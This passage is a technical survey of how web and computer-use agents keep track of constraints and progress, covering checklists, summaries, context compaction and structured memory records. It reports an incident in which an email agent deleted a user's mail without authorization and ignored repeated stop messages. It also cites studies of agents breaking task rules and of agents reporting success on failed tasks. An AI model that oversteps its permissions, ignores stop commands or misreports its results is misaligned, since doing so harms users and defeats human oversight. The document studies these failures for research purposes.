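| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 60.73 | 9.35 | 7.38 | $0.147 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | 57.10 | 11.46 | 5.59 | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 64.95 | 10.40 | 16.14 | $0.736 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | 63.23 | 11.69 | 12.92 | $0.755 |

The agents wrote about a quarter to a third more text when they kept the record, but they took fewer turns, and the total cost fell slightly. The comparison is between keeping a record and keeping none, so it doesn't show that re-checking every item works better than updating one item at a time. The record can also be wrong, because the agent assesses its own progress.

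More judgments also mean more chances for error. Suppose each judgment has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Re-checking four items at each of ten steps requires 40 judgments, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. Updating one item per step requires only ten judgments, and the chance falls to about 40%. But a full re-check can correct a mistake at the next step, while the one-item rule leaves it in place until the model picks that item again. This advantage of re-checking is smaller if the model keeps misreading the same page in the same way.

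### Checking a subgoal and replanning

Aghzal and colleagues check progress one subgoal at a time. A model first writes a plan as a list of subgoals, such as filtering by price. After the agent has worked on a subgoal, a language model reads the task, the resulting page and the action history to check whether the subgoal's postconditions (the effects it was supposed to have) hold. It answers yes or no with an explanation.

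In one example, an agent looking for deals at the Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park, had to select the park from a menu. It opened the menu twice but failed all three times it tried to choose the park. The checker correctly reported that the agent had never selected it. A check that compared the page before and after each click would probably have counted the two clicks that opened the menu as successes.

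If a subgoal keeps failing, the system replans. The model can keep the subgoals already achieved and plan only the rest, or discard the plan and start over. Aghzal and colleagues allowed one round of replanning and found that it substantially improved subgoal completion and task success. Part of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt.

The checker is useful but unreliable. When the researchers reviewed 50 of its decisions, they agreed with 41, or 82%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The human-written plans averaged about three subgoals, and if the checker judged each correctly 82% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right only 55% of the time.

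Subgoal checks can also leave a subgoal marked as accomplished when it no longer holds. Once a subgoal passes, the agent moves on, and the prompt for its next actions lists that subgoal as accomplished. If the plan put "show availability" before "set group size", both could pass even though the results were never updated for the new group size. Replanning might not help, because a model that keeps the old plan is instructed not to repeat completed steps, so only starting over would clear the mark.

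Replanning can lose requirements too. Aghzal and colleagues also tested plans written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. After replanning, the share of human-written steps missing from these plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This increase probably overstates the loss, because the agent was told to leave out steps it had already completed, and some of the missing steps may be of that kind.

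### Progress ledgers

Some systems assess the whole request at each turn instead of keeping a status for each constraint. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a team of agents led by an "Orchestrator", which assigns work such as browsing or writing code. It keeps a task ledger of facts, guesses and a plan. At each turn it also writes a progress ledger by answering five questions:

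- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

A counter goes up whenever the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. Once the count exceeds two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, revises the task ledger and the plan, and has the other agents clear their contexts.

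The Orchestrator answers the first question afresh every time, so the ledger has no separate mark for availability that could go stale. But the ledger also has no entry showing that the group size is still missing, so the Orchestrator has to work that out from the request and the conversation at each turn. The counter wouldn't help with the constructed Brooks Camp failure either, because every step there looks like progress.

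The measured results don't show whether the ledger itself works. Replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one reduced performance by 31% on the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools. But the simpler version also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to the other agents. When Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to label errors in the system's logs, the second most common error was insufficient verification, so asking whether the request was satisfied didn't reliably produce a careful check.

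In 2024, the process also took dozens of model calls for one task, and perhaps several dollars and tens of minutes. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which has the same kind of Orchestrator, writes the ledger for the current step of the plan and asks for the user's approval before adopting a new plan. Because the ledger focuses on the current step, it is more like a subgoal check, and the system may not notice that an earlier step has been undone.

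### Checking less often

Abrich argues that checking every step does more harm than good. If a checker wrongly rejects a sound step with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε at 5%, that chance is 72.3% over 25 steps. He therefore checks only commits, the actions that change stored data, such as submitting a form or sending a message. Typical office tasks have one to three commits, and with three the chance of a false alarm falls to about 14%.

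The argument applies best to a checker that can halt the task. A false alarm in a checklist only reopens an item, which the agent can then check again. Checking only at commits also doesn't work for many constraints. The Brooks Camp agent looked up availability but never submitted a booking, so such a system would never have run a check.

Strict checks can also make an agent much less useful. Abrich tested a system made by his employer, OpenAdapt.AI, on 52 runs of administrative tasks in health care. The system reduced the share of runs with silent errors, in which an agent reports success on a failed task, from 61.5% to 1.9%. But it referred 45 runs to a person, and the share of tasks completed without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%.

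### Recording what each mark depends on

A system can avoid many stale marks without re-checking everything if it records which checklist items depend on others. At Brooks Camp, the availability shown depends on the date and the group size, so ordinary code could reset the availability item to pending whenever either changes, with no extra model call.

*REMM* (2026) applies this idea to robots that move objects. Suppose a robot puts an object in a bowl and carries the bowl to its destination. If the robot later sees the object outside the bowl, the system withdraws the record that the object was inside. The goal of transporting the object becomes pending again, because its completion depended on that record. The system keeps its records of the bowl's location and of unrelated completed goals.

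*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) gives a general account of the problem for agents with long-term memory. Direct revision updates the states that new evidence settles by itself:

Dₜ = {s ∈ Sₜ : xₜ updates or contradicts s}

Here xₜ is the new evidence and Sₜ is the set of stored states. Cascade revision then finds other states and planned actions that must change because they relied on something now invalid. In the constructed failure, setting the group size to four directly settles the group-size item, while the availability item needs a cascade revision. Avenir-Web's rule allows only one of these two updates.

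The paper also warns against resetting everything connected to a change, since a conclusion can still hold when one piece of evidence for it no longer applies. If Brooks Camp has no places for one person, it has none for four, so the old results would still give the right answer. Resetting the item would add one unnecessary click on "Check Availability", which is a much smaller problem than reporting the wrong availability on another date. Needless resets waste more time when the agent has to reread several pages of search results.

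In Chen and colleagues' system, a model writes such links from the user's instruction at the start of the task. A requirement becomes ready only when the agent has established everything it depends on. At Brooks Camp, the availability item would not be ready until the agent had established both the date and the group size, so the agent would have less reason to check availability too early. After each action, the system examines the outcomes the action could have affected, and it can confirm several from one screen. If observations contradict each other, it marks the requirement as conflicted until new evidence resolves the contradiction. The extra model calls used a median of 1.7% of all tokens.

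There is little evidence that the links themselves help. On 117 phone tasks, adding the full record of requirements, values and links raised success from 12.0% to 28.2%, but much of the benefit may have come from carrying information between apps. A narrower test removed the links but kept the facts and open requirements. The system used the correct value in 14 of 18 cases with the links and in 12 without them, but those cases covered only nine form fields, each tested twice.

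Links written from the instruction can't cover everything a particular site will do. A booking form might clear the group size when the agent changes the date, although nothing in the instruction suggests it. A session might also expire and empty the whole form without any action by the agent. To catch such changes, the system could compare the form with the recorded values whenever the page reloads and reopen any item that no longer matches.

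## Windows and summaries of a long history

A web agent can check a form against a recorded date only if that date is still in its prompt. The memory module selects which information from earlier steps goes into the next prompt, usually in one of three ways. The table shows each one for an agent that has spent 30 steps opening product pages to find a bag from a particular seller.

| Method | What the prompt contains at step 31 | What the agent can lose |
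|---|---|---|
| Full history | All 30 steps, with their pages | Nothing outright, but the model may overlook a seller it read about at step 4 |
| History window | Only steps 26 to 30 | Every bag it ruled out before step 26 |
| Summary plus window | A short account of steps 1 to 25, then steps 26 to 30 in full | Any bag or seller that the summary leaves out |

Models use long prompts less well than short ones, so keeping the full history may not be the safest choice. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) measured this in logs of agents that searched the web. The agents mentioned about a third of the search results in their next turn, whether a search returned 5 results or 41. But they were less likely to ever use a result if the prompt was already long when it arrived, even when they had the same number of chances left to use it.

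A history window avoids this problem by keeping only the most recent steps. At Brooks Camp, a five-step window would still have included the click on "31" when the agent decided to stop at step 10. One step later, the click would have dropped out of the window, though the form would still have shown the date. But a shopping site doesn't show which bags the agent has ruled out.

With a summary, the information lost depends on what the model writes down. The web agent in *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates its summary at every step. It either condenses the latest step into its own short note or, once a piece of work is finished, merges that step with several older notes. One merged note records that a candidate "does not fit all criteria after checking several sources". The note omits which criterion the candidate failed, so if the user later relaxed a criterion, the agent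 would have to investigate the candidate again.

### Avenir-Web's running summary

Avenir-Web combines a summary with a window. It divides the episode into chunks of W = 5 steps, and Li and colleagues write the record of chunk *k* as

B(k) = {(aᵢ, oᵢ, Sᵢ)}, for i from (k − 1)W + 1 to kW

At the end of each chunk, the system updates its summary:

M(k) = G(M(k−1), B(k), E(k))

- M(k) is the summary after chunk *k*, and M(k−1) is the summary before it.
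- B(k) holds the chunk's five steps, each with its action aᵢ, its observed outcome oᵢ and the state of the page Sᵢ.
- E(k) holds short notes on the errors that occurred during the chunk.
- G is the language model that writes the new summary from these three inputs.

G reads each step in full only once. By step 50, a detail from step 1 is still in the summary only if the first summary included it and all nine later rewrites kept it.

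When an action fails, a model immediately writes a short note about it, and the system adds the note to the summary buffer so that it outlasts the step. Li and colleagues say this keeps critical failures from being lost in summarization. But the equation offers less protection than that, because E(k) covers only the current chunk. An error from chunk 1 would reach chunk 3 only through the summary, unless the system also keeps the notes word for word.

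Successful steps get no such note. If the agent opens a bag's product page and finds the wrong seller, every action has worked, so only the summary can record that the agent ruled out the bag. A note about a calendar icon that didn't respond may therefore be kept longer than the date the agent eventually chose.

The Brooks Camp run is too short to test this design. It lasted ten steps, so the agent never had more than one summary in its prompt, covering steps 1 to 5. Li and colleagues found that the agent completed more tasks with the running summary than with a five-step window or the full history, but they tested only 50 tasks.

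### How small losses add up

Suppose, for illustration, that each summary keeps a given detail with probability 0.98. An episode of 50 steps produces ten summaries, so a detail from the first five steps survives them all with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A detail from step 30 goes through only five summaries and survives with probability of about 0.90. If the agent needs five details from the first five steps, and their losses are independent, all five survive to the end only 36% of the time.

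Each time an agent summarizes its history, it may lose a detail, so summarizing more often adds risk. Ye and colleagues assume a 1% loss each time an agent rewrites its whole history, which gives a detail a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Under the same assumption, an agent that summarized every five steps would make only 20 rewrites in 100 steps, and the detail's chance of surviving would be about 82%. But each of those summaries would have to compress five steps, so it would probably lose more than 1%.

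### What repeating the request protects

Avenir-Web repeats the user's request in every prompt, so summaries can't remove it, but they can still drop what the agent worked out from it, such as the calendar date, the filters it has already set and the candidates it has ruled out.

Some of these losses are easy to repair. An agent that has forgotten whether it set a price filter can often check the page. An agent that has forgotten which date it chose can work it out again, but it may get a different answer. If the task says "next Saturday", which could reasonably mean 24 or 31 January, the agent might check two campgrounds for different dates and then recommend the one with more space.

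Forgotten candidates are harder to recover because they appear nowhere on the current page. An agent looking for a bag from one seller may waste steps reopening pages, and an agent looking for the cheapest sofa may give a wrong answer because it will compare only the sofas it still remembers.

A checklist item such as "Entry date shows 31 January 2026" can preserve the date, because it goes into every prompt without passing through the summary.

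### When the summary replaces the instruction

Many coding agents and general assistants don't keep the user's request separate from the rest of the history. When the prompt gets too long, the system replaces the whole conversation, including the user's messages, with a summary. Developers call this compaction. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the agent then works only from the summary, and existing research mostly offers no formal guarantee of what the summary keeps.

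In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting mail in bulk, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she explained that the larger inbox had triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the same explanation and attributes it to her.

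Her screenshot also shows the agent carrying on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The loss of her earlier instruction in compaction may explain why the deletions started, but it can't easily explain why the agent ignored these new messages.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest deletions and wait for approval. Once the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion.

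| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and it had dropped the constraint in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. Restating the constraint more than halved the violations but did not end them, so repeating the request may not be enough to keep an agent within its constraints. The remaining violations may have occurred because a summary can also misstate the task. In one published session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, which conflicts with an instruction to wait.

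In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted one of 15 constraints into the first user message of long chats, tool-use sessions and web research sessions. They ran most compaction methods on 750 such cases. On average, the methods kept only 17% of the constraints. Summaries of shorter histories kept far more, around 90% in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. With one summarizer, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share kept in tool-use sessions from 9.1% to 22.0%.

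### Which constraints disappear

The 17% figure comes mostly from small or open models and from constraints that the researchers added to unrelated conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. The figure was about 75% with a second judging model, so it depends somewhat on which model does the judging.

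Summaries dropped 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover a feature requirement from its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Web pages also display only some of a task's constraints. An agent can read the date and group size on a booking form, but nothing on the page relates to a request not to add insurance until the agent reaches the insurance option, perhaps many steps later. If the system has compacted the request away by then, nothing will remind the agent of it.

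Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules through repeated summaries in tasks where an agent had to rebuild an existing program. The rules banned copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original.

| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

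The rate of loss fell after the first summary, whereas the calculation above assumed it was constant. At the first summary's rate, only about 3% of the rules would have remained after ten summaries. Rules that survive the first summary may be the ones a model treats as important. The average also combines very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. All of them had explicit instructions to include constraints in their summaries.

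The study shows that task scores can hide the loss of a rule. Forcing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to compact more often made little difference to their scores, even though each compaction was another chance to lose a rule. The study doesn't show that losing a rule made the agents break it, because they had started cheating before the first compaction.

Two other papers report heavy losses from compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found that it destroyed 60% of facts and 54% of project constraints, after which the model used reasonable defaults without any error message. A web agent that lost the group size might similarly accept a site's default of one person. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62.0% of general knowledge, such as coding conventions, survived compaction, but only 31.5% of facts about particular events did. A list of bags already ruled out is closer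 to the second kind. Each paper uses its results to argue for its own memory system.

### Shortening without rewriting

One alternative is to remove old page content and leave the rest of the history unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which replacing old observations with placeholders worked as well as summarizing them and cost less. The paper infers that constraints disappear because a model rewrites the history, not because the history gets shorter.

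Little evidence supports that inference. As Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in the cited study kept the original task in the prompt, so neither could have lost the task's rules. Wang and colleagues also tested a window that keeps only the last five turns, without rewriting them, and it lost almost all of the constraints placed at the start. A constraint seems safe when the system keeps the message that contains it, whatever happens to the rest of the history.

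Placeholders work better if the agent can get the missing content back. *Folio* (2026) describes a system that shortens a history with ordinary code and lets the agent look up what the code removed. A typical operation cut the prompt from 242,000 to 64,000 tokens in 0.6 seconds, while a summary written by a model took 101 seconds. Manus, a general-purpose agent, drops the text of a web page but keeps its address. Reopening the address is less reliable for a booking site, because the page may have changed and its address may not include the date or group size the agent entered.

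The agent also has to know that something is missing, since an agent that has lost all trace of a rule has little reason to search for it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it, but this didn't improve task scores.

### Repeating the to-do list

Some developers repeat the agent's goals near the end of the prompt. In 2025, the agent Manus kept a file called todo.md and rewrote it as it completed items. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, long enough for the agent to forget earlier goals (Ji, 2025, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). Each rewrite put the plan back near the end of the prompt, where the model was less likely to overlook it.

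Three months later, Manus had stopped using the file. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji recalled that "maybe one third" of the agent's actions in early logs were updates to the list. He said the method still worked but wasted tokens, and a separate planning agent now managed the plan.

According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the first version of its coding agent, Claude Code, had a to-do list but often lost track of what it had to do, so the developers added a reminder every five turns. Later models needed the list less, and the reminders made them stick to it when they should have changed it. Anthropic replaced the list with a tool whose entries the model can alter or delete. Neither company published measurements of how much the repetition helped.

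Avenir-Web puts its checklist at the end of every prompt, but the main model doesn't use any actions to update it, which avoids the problem that Manus ran into. The list's fixed wording could still cause the rigidity that Anthropic describes.

Claude Code now reloads some instructions from disk after compaction, so they don't depend on the summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that this includes a project's main instruction file but not rules that load only alongside particular files, and it recommends moving any rule that must persist into the main file. Wang and colleagues automated a similar idea by having a small model copy constraints from the user's messages into a separate list, which the system attached to each summary. The list retained more than 90% of the constraints.

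## Structured notes that hold constraints

An agent's notes can keep a constraint through every summary and still not record enough to determine the next step. For example, if an agent has to delete three specific expenses from a long list, notes that contain only the three names don't show which expenses it has already deleted.

*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* argues that this is a general weakness of memory that only stores what an agent has seen. The agent may find the right value in its notes but not know whether that value is still needed, already used or ruled out. It has to work this out from the history at every step, which gets harder as similar entries pile up.

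In the paper's example, the deletion task, the agent with plain notes deleted some of the expenses, went back over parts of the list and reached the 100-step limit. With a record that gave each expense a status, the same agent finished in 31 steps. This is a single task chosen to illustrate the design, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often.

### The fields of ATMem's record

The paper's design, Active Task-Driving Memory (ATMem), uses a record with one part for the whole task and another for the items. An item is the smallest thing the agent can act on, such as an expense with its name, amount and category.

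| Field | What it contains | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | "Harvest" or "execute" | To know whether it is still collecting information or already acting on it |
| Remaining files | Sources it hasn't read | To avoid acting on an incomplete list |
| Completed files | Sources it has read | To avoid reading them again |
| Constraints | Conditions from the request, such as a date range | To decide which items qualify |
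| Schema fields | The details to record for every item | To collect the same details each time |
| Schema lock | A mark that the list of details is final | To keep the format from changing between steps |
| Items | Each item's identifier, details and status | To find the next item that needs work |

An item's status is "remaining", "finished" or "skipped". "Skipped" records a decision about one item, which the agent may make late, for instance when a closer reading shows that an expense is a duplicate. A constraint, by contrast, applies to every item, including those the agent hasn't found yet.

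The prompt published with the paper is simpler than this design. It has a general "context" field that could hold constraints, but no separate fields for constraints, files or the lock, so it's unclear how closely the tested agent followed the full structure. The prompt does add a reason for each skipped item. If the user later relaxes a constraint, the agent can use those reasons to find items worth reconsidering. AgentFold's note about a failed candidate didn't allow this.

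### March expenses, update by update

At each step, the system puts the current record mₜ into the prompt along with the instruction, the current screen and the earlier history. From the model's response, it then extracts three things:

(mₜ₊₁, ρₜ, aₜ)

Here mₜ₊₁ is the updated record, ρₜ is the model's reasoning and aₜ is the next action. The updated record goes into the next prompt. Unlike in Avenir-Web, the model that chooses the action also rewrites the record, and it can change any number of entries.

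Suppose a user wants an agent to copy the expenses dated March 2026 from two lists of receipts into an expense tracker. The table shows the record after four of the updates.

| Part of the record | After reading list A | After reading list B | After saving the taxi | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | harvest | execute | execute | execute |
| Remaining files | list B | none | none | none |
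| Completed files | list A | lists A and B | lists A and B | lists A and B |
| Constraint | dated 1–31 March 2026 | dated 1–31 March 2026 | dated 1–31 March 2026 | dated 1–31 March 2026 |
| Taxi, $18, 3 March | remaining | remaining | finished | finished |
| Hotel, $140, 28 February | skipped | skipped | skipped | skipped |
| Parking, $9, 31 March | not yet found | remaining | remaining | finished |

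After list A, the taxi is the only expense the agent knows it has to enter. If the record held only items, the agent could enter the taxi, see that nothing remained and stop, but the entry for list B prevents this. The hotel stays in the record even though the agent will never enter it, so the agent doesn't have to judge it again if it finds the same receipt later.

The model writes the new record in the same response as the action, before it can see the result. If it clicks "Save" and marks the taxi as finished in one response, and the tracker then rejects the entry, the record will be wrong. The prompt asks for the update "in the same step after a successful operation", which a model could take to mean either alongside the action or after seeing that it succeeded. It would be safer to mark the taxi as finished only once the tracker shows the new expense.

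An agent that rewrites its whole record must also copy it correctly every time. In one published run, an agent took 58 steps to move three recipes from photos into a recipe app, carrying the recipe text in its record as it worked. Once a photo was off the screen, the agent could easily miss a copying error in an ingredient. It could still recover the right text from the earlier history, which stays in the prompt, but only if it suspected an error.

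Locking the record too early can cause trouble. Suppose the agent decides after list A that each expense needs a description, an amount and a date, then finds that the tracker also requires a payment method. The locked record has no place for it, so the agent would have to either guess or unlock the record and reopen both lists. The agent could avoid this by looking at the empty form before reading the receipts.

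### From phones to websites

ATMem's developers built it for Android phones and trained and tested their agent there. Much of the design would work on the web with small changes. The list of files could become a list of sites, tabs or pages of search results, and the items could be products or job advertisements.

Items are harder to identify on websites because a search page may change its order between visits, which makes "third result" a poor identifier. The product's URL, or its name together with the seller, would be more reliable. The number of result pages may also be unknown at the start, so the agent can't list them all as remaining, and an empty list might only mean that it hasn't clicked "Next" yet.

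The record helps most when a task covers several items, like the search for Nissans and Hondas. It would add little to the Brooks Camp task, which has one date, one group size and one result to read. ATMem's prompt instructs the agent to leave the record empty unless it has to store or compare information across steps. After training, the agent used the record in only about a third of the tasks on a standard phone benchmark.

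### Typed notes in NorthCUA

Some information, such as a rule about who should receive a file, doesn't belong in a list of similar items. NorthCUA, a computer-use agent from the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, keeps this kind of information in separate notes. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), the agent can write a note whenever it finds something it expects to need again. Each note has one of six types. The examples below are hypothetical.

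| Type | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Something the agent has found | The projector costs $420 |
| Constraint | A rule the result must satisfy | The projector and screen must cost less than $450 together |
| Decision | A choice the agent has made | "Next Saturday" means 31 January |
| Correction | A mistake and how to fix it | The first price left out delivery |
| Precaution | Something to watch for | Changing the date clears the group size |
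| Checkpoint | Progress and unfinished work | Projector chosen, screen still to find |

A decision note keeps the agent's interpretation of a phrase such as "next Saturday", which repeating the request can't do.

NorthCUA stores its notes separately from the summary of the history and adds the active ones to later prompts, up to a size limit. A new note can replace an outdated one. The agent can make several tool calls in one response, so it can write a note without using a separate turn, whereas Manus needs one to update its to-do list.

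Note types help only if the agent chooses the right one. The note tool defaults to "fact", so an agent that doesn't set the type could easily store a constraint as a fact. If the system then had to leave out some notes for lack of space, it couldn't rely on the type to identify the constraints it should keep.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a task in which the agent had to keep track of a constraint for a long time. The agent worked for a photographer with two clients. Sarah had paid her $800 invoice in full, so she was to get her complete gallery. Emily had paid only $250 of her $500 invoice, so she was to get a watermarked preview and a reminder about the balance. The agent had to match the invoices to bank payments before it could tell what each client should get.

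At decision 46, the agent noted that Emily owed $250 and should get only the preview. By decision 150, the system had condensed the history, but the prompt still contained both details. At decision 233, the agent's draft to Emily had the right file attached. The agent sent the email, checked the sent copy at decision 236 and received full credit for the task.

The agent had to work out Emily's balance from the bank records, so repeating the original request wouldn't have preserved it. But the condensed history also kept the rule, so the case doesn't show that the agent needed the note. The example is also a single success selected for a case study.

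Notes help only if the agent writes them. In another published NorthCUA task, making an animated logo, only four of the agent's 253 tool calls were notes, though that may have been all it needed. The agent has to recognize that a detail will matter when it first sees it, but some details matter only because of something on a later page. For example, an agent comparing two bags may not note the first one's delivery policy until it sees that the second can't arrive in time.

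### A table of candidates inside a plan

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* separates what the agent plans to try from what it has found. The plan is a tree with three kinds of node. An AND node, such as finding a projector and finding a screen, succeeds only if all its parts do. An OR node, such as buying the two together or separately, succeeds if one of its alternatives works. An action node is a single step, such as a click.

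For tasks that involve choosing among items, the system adds a table with a row for each candidate and columns for its attributes and the constraints. In the paper's example, an agent looks for a projector and an outdoor screen. The table below leaves out the Bluetooth column because every candidate met that requirement.

| Candidate | Price | Native 1080p | Brightness (ANSI lumens) | Screen included | Status |
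|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector A | $420 | yes | 350 | no | To explore: needs a screen under $30 |
| Projector B with screen | $460 | yes | 400 | yes | Deleted: over budget |
| Projector C | $390 | no | 500 | no | Deleted: no native 1080p |
| Projector A with 80-inch screen | $445 | yes | 350 | yes | Candidate: meets all constraints |

The agent needs the table to choose the cheapest or best item. The system's instructions also require the model to record exact values. If the user raised the budget to $475, an agent that had recorded "$460" for Projector B, rather than "too expensive", would know to reconsider it.

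When the system expands or repairs part of the plan, it retrieves the candidates that satisfy the most constraints. This helps the agent keep track of promising items, but it favors products the agent has already examined. The agent will have confirmed few constraints for a projector whose page it hasn't opened, even if that projector is the best one.

The table can only track constraints that have a column. The example closely matches one of the shopping tasks used to test the system. That task has a budget of $450 and also requires keystone correction, a feature that straightens a slanted image, but the table has no column for this feature. If the example was meant for that task, "meets all constraints" was premature. The table can gain columns as the agent learns more, which avoids the problem with ATMem's lock, but the agent must then fill in each new column for every earlier candidate.

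The extraction prompt causes other gaps because it has the model list the properties of the items and ignore general instructions about the task. The table would therefore omit instructions such as "Do not add to cart", which appears in many of the shopping tasks. The agent still sees this instruction in the task description but has no separate record of it.

The same prompt can also make the constraints too strict, because it asks for attributes that the request only implies. For instance, a request for three desks that "differ in brand or surface finish" makes both attributes relevant but doesn't require any particular brand or finish. According to the paper, overly strict constraints are why the table lowered scores on easier tasks.

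| Tasks | Agent's model | Judged by | Success without the table (%) | Success with the table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard shopping | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | people | 58.3 | 63.3 |
| Hard shopping | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | three models, averaged | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Easy shopping | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | three models, averaged | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| Easy WebVoyager | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | three models, averaged | 78.3 | 73.8 |
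| Hard shopping | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | three models, averaged | 46.7 | 45.6 |

The gain on hard shopping tasks is small, since five percentage points in the human ratings amount to three of the 60 tasks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the table didn't help. The paper suggests that this model could keep track of constraints and alternatives with the plan alone.

### Writing memory at every step or only on request

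NorthCUA writes a note when the agent asks for one, while ATMem's model produces a record in every response, even if the record is empty. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two web agents with a similar difference. One, built on the open-source framework BrowserGym, writes to its memory at every step. The other, the open-source agent AgentOccam, relies on summaries unless it uses an optional action to save a note.

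The benchmark has 532 tedious tasks on simulated websites. Some require the agent to collect a lot of information, such as all the review scores on a category page. Others require it to carry information between pages, for instance by reading a shop's pricing rules and later applying them to an order. People got only about half of the tasks right, often because they missed an instruction or miscounted.

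Miyai and colleagues found that BrowserGym did better on the tasks with the most information to remember, which they attribute to its explicit memory. The difference was also large on the 65 tasks that involve more than one website, but the overall scores were much closer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Model | BrowserGym, several sites | AgentOccam, several sites | BrowserGym, all tasks | AgentOccam, all tasks |
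|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4 | 12.3 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.5 | 3.1 | 37.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

The two agents differ in more than their memory, so some of the gap on tasks that span several sites may come from how they move between sites. These tasks do seem like a good test of memory, because the agent has to take information from one site to another. But AgentOccam also did better on some single sites. With GPT-5, it completed 56.4% of the shopping tasks, compared with 43.6% for BrowserGym. A fair test of the memory field would add it to AgentOccam and change nothing else.

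An agent with a note tool can still struggle with tasks that span several sites. NorthCUA's web agent has such a tool, but on a corrected version of WebArena its largest model completed only 17 of the 48 multi-site tasks (35%), compared with 76.3% of the single-site tasks. The multi-site tasks were also longer, so memory was probably only part of the difficulty.

An agent that writes notes may still leave out something important. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* includes a run in which AgentOccam had to find three trends in festive clothing on Pinterest, give the color of each, and find shoes and a purse to match. Its note listed light pink for the first trend and powder peach for the second, but no color for the third. The agent found accessories for the first two. For the third, it searched for a purse without specifying a color, then stopped and reported failure.

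The paper presents this as a case of stopping too early, but the incomplete note may have contributed. A table with a color column would have shown the missing value as an empty cell, and the system could have sent the agent back to fill it before shopping.

### Correcting a wrong entry

A structured record can make a mistake last longer. If the agent misreads a price once and records it, the wrong price may reappear at every later step. The designs differ in how easily the agent can correct such mistakes.

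In ATMem, the model can correct any entry the next time it writes the record, but it can change a correct entry just as easily. In NorthCUA, the agent can replace a wrong note. If it adds a second note instead, later prompts may contain both, and the agent has to decide which to trust.

*STRUCTUREDAGENT* uses more rules. After looking at a page, a model can add, update or delete candidates in the table, and a second prompt checks the result against the constraints. That check would flag a $460 set if the budget is $450. But the second prompt doesn't include the page, so the check can't detect that the table has the wrong price and the set really costs $440.

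Deletion is hard to undo in this system because the prompt forbids updates to a deleted candidate. This keeps the agent from examining the same bad option twice. But if the agent deleted a set because it misread the price, it could recover only by adding the set again as a new candidate, and it has little reason to look again at a set it has rejected.

Some candidates may never get into the table. The prompt allows the model to add an item only if it satisfies at least 60% of the constraints, based on values visible on the page. A search page might show a desk's price but not its height range or whether it has a cable tray. The desk would then satisfy only one of three constraints, and the agent would have no record of it unless it opened the product page. One of the prompt's examples adds a desk that appears to fall below the threshold, so models may not apply the rule consistently.

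A simple safeguard would be to store the page address with every value and reread the page before using the value to make a final choice. This would require one extra visit for the winning candidate, though it wouldn't recover a good candidate that the agent had wrongly rejected.

### Handing constraints to another agent

Records matter more when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent may not have seen any of the earlier pages. For example, after Magentic-One's Orchestrator has the other agents clear their contexts, its next instructions must include any constraints they still need.

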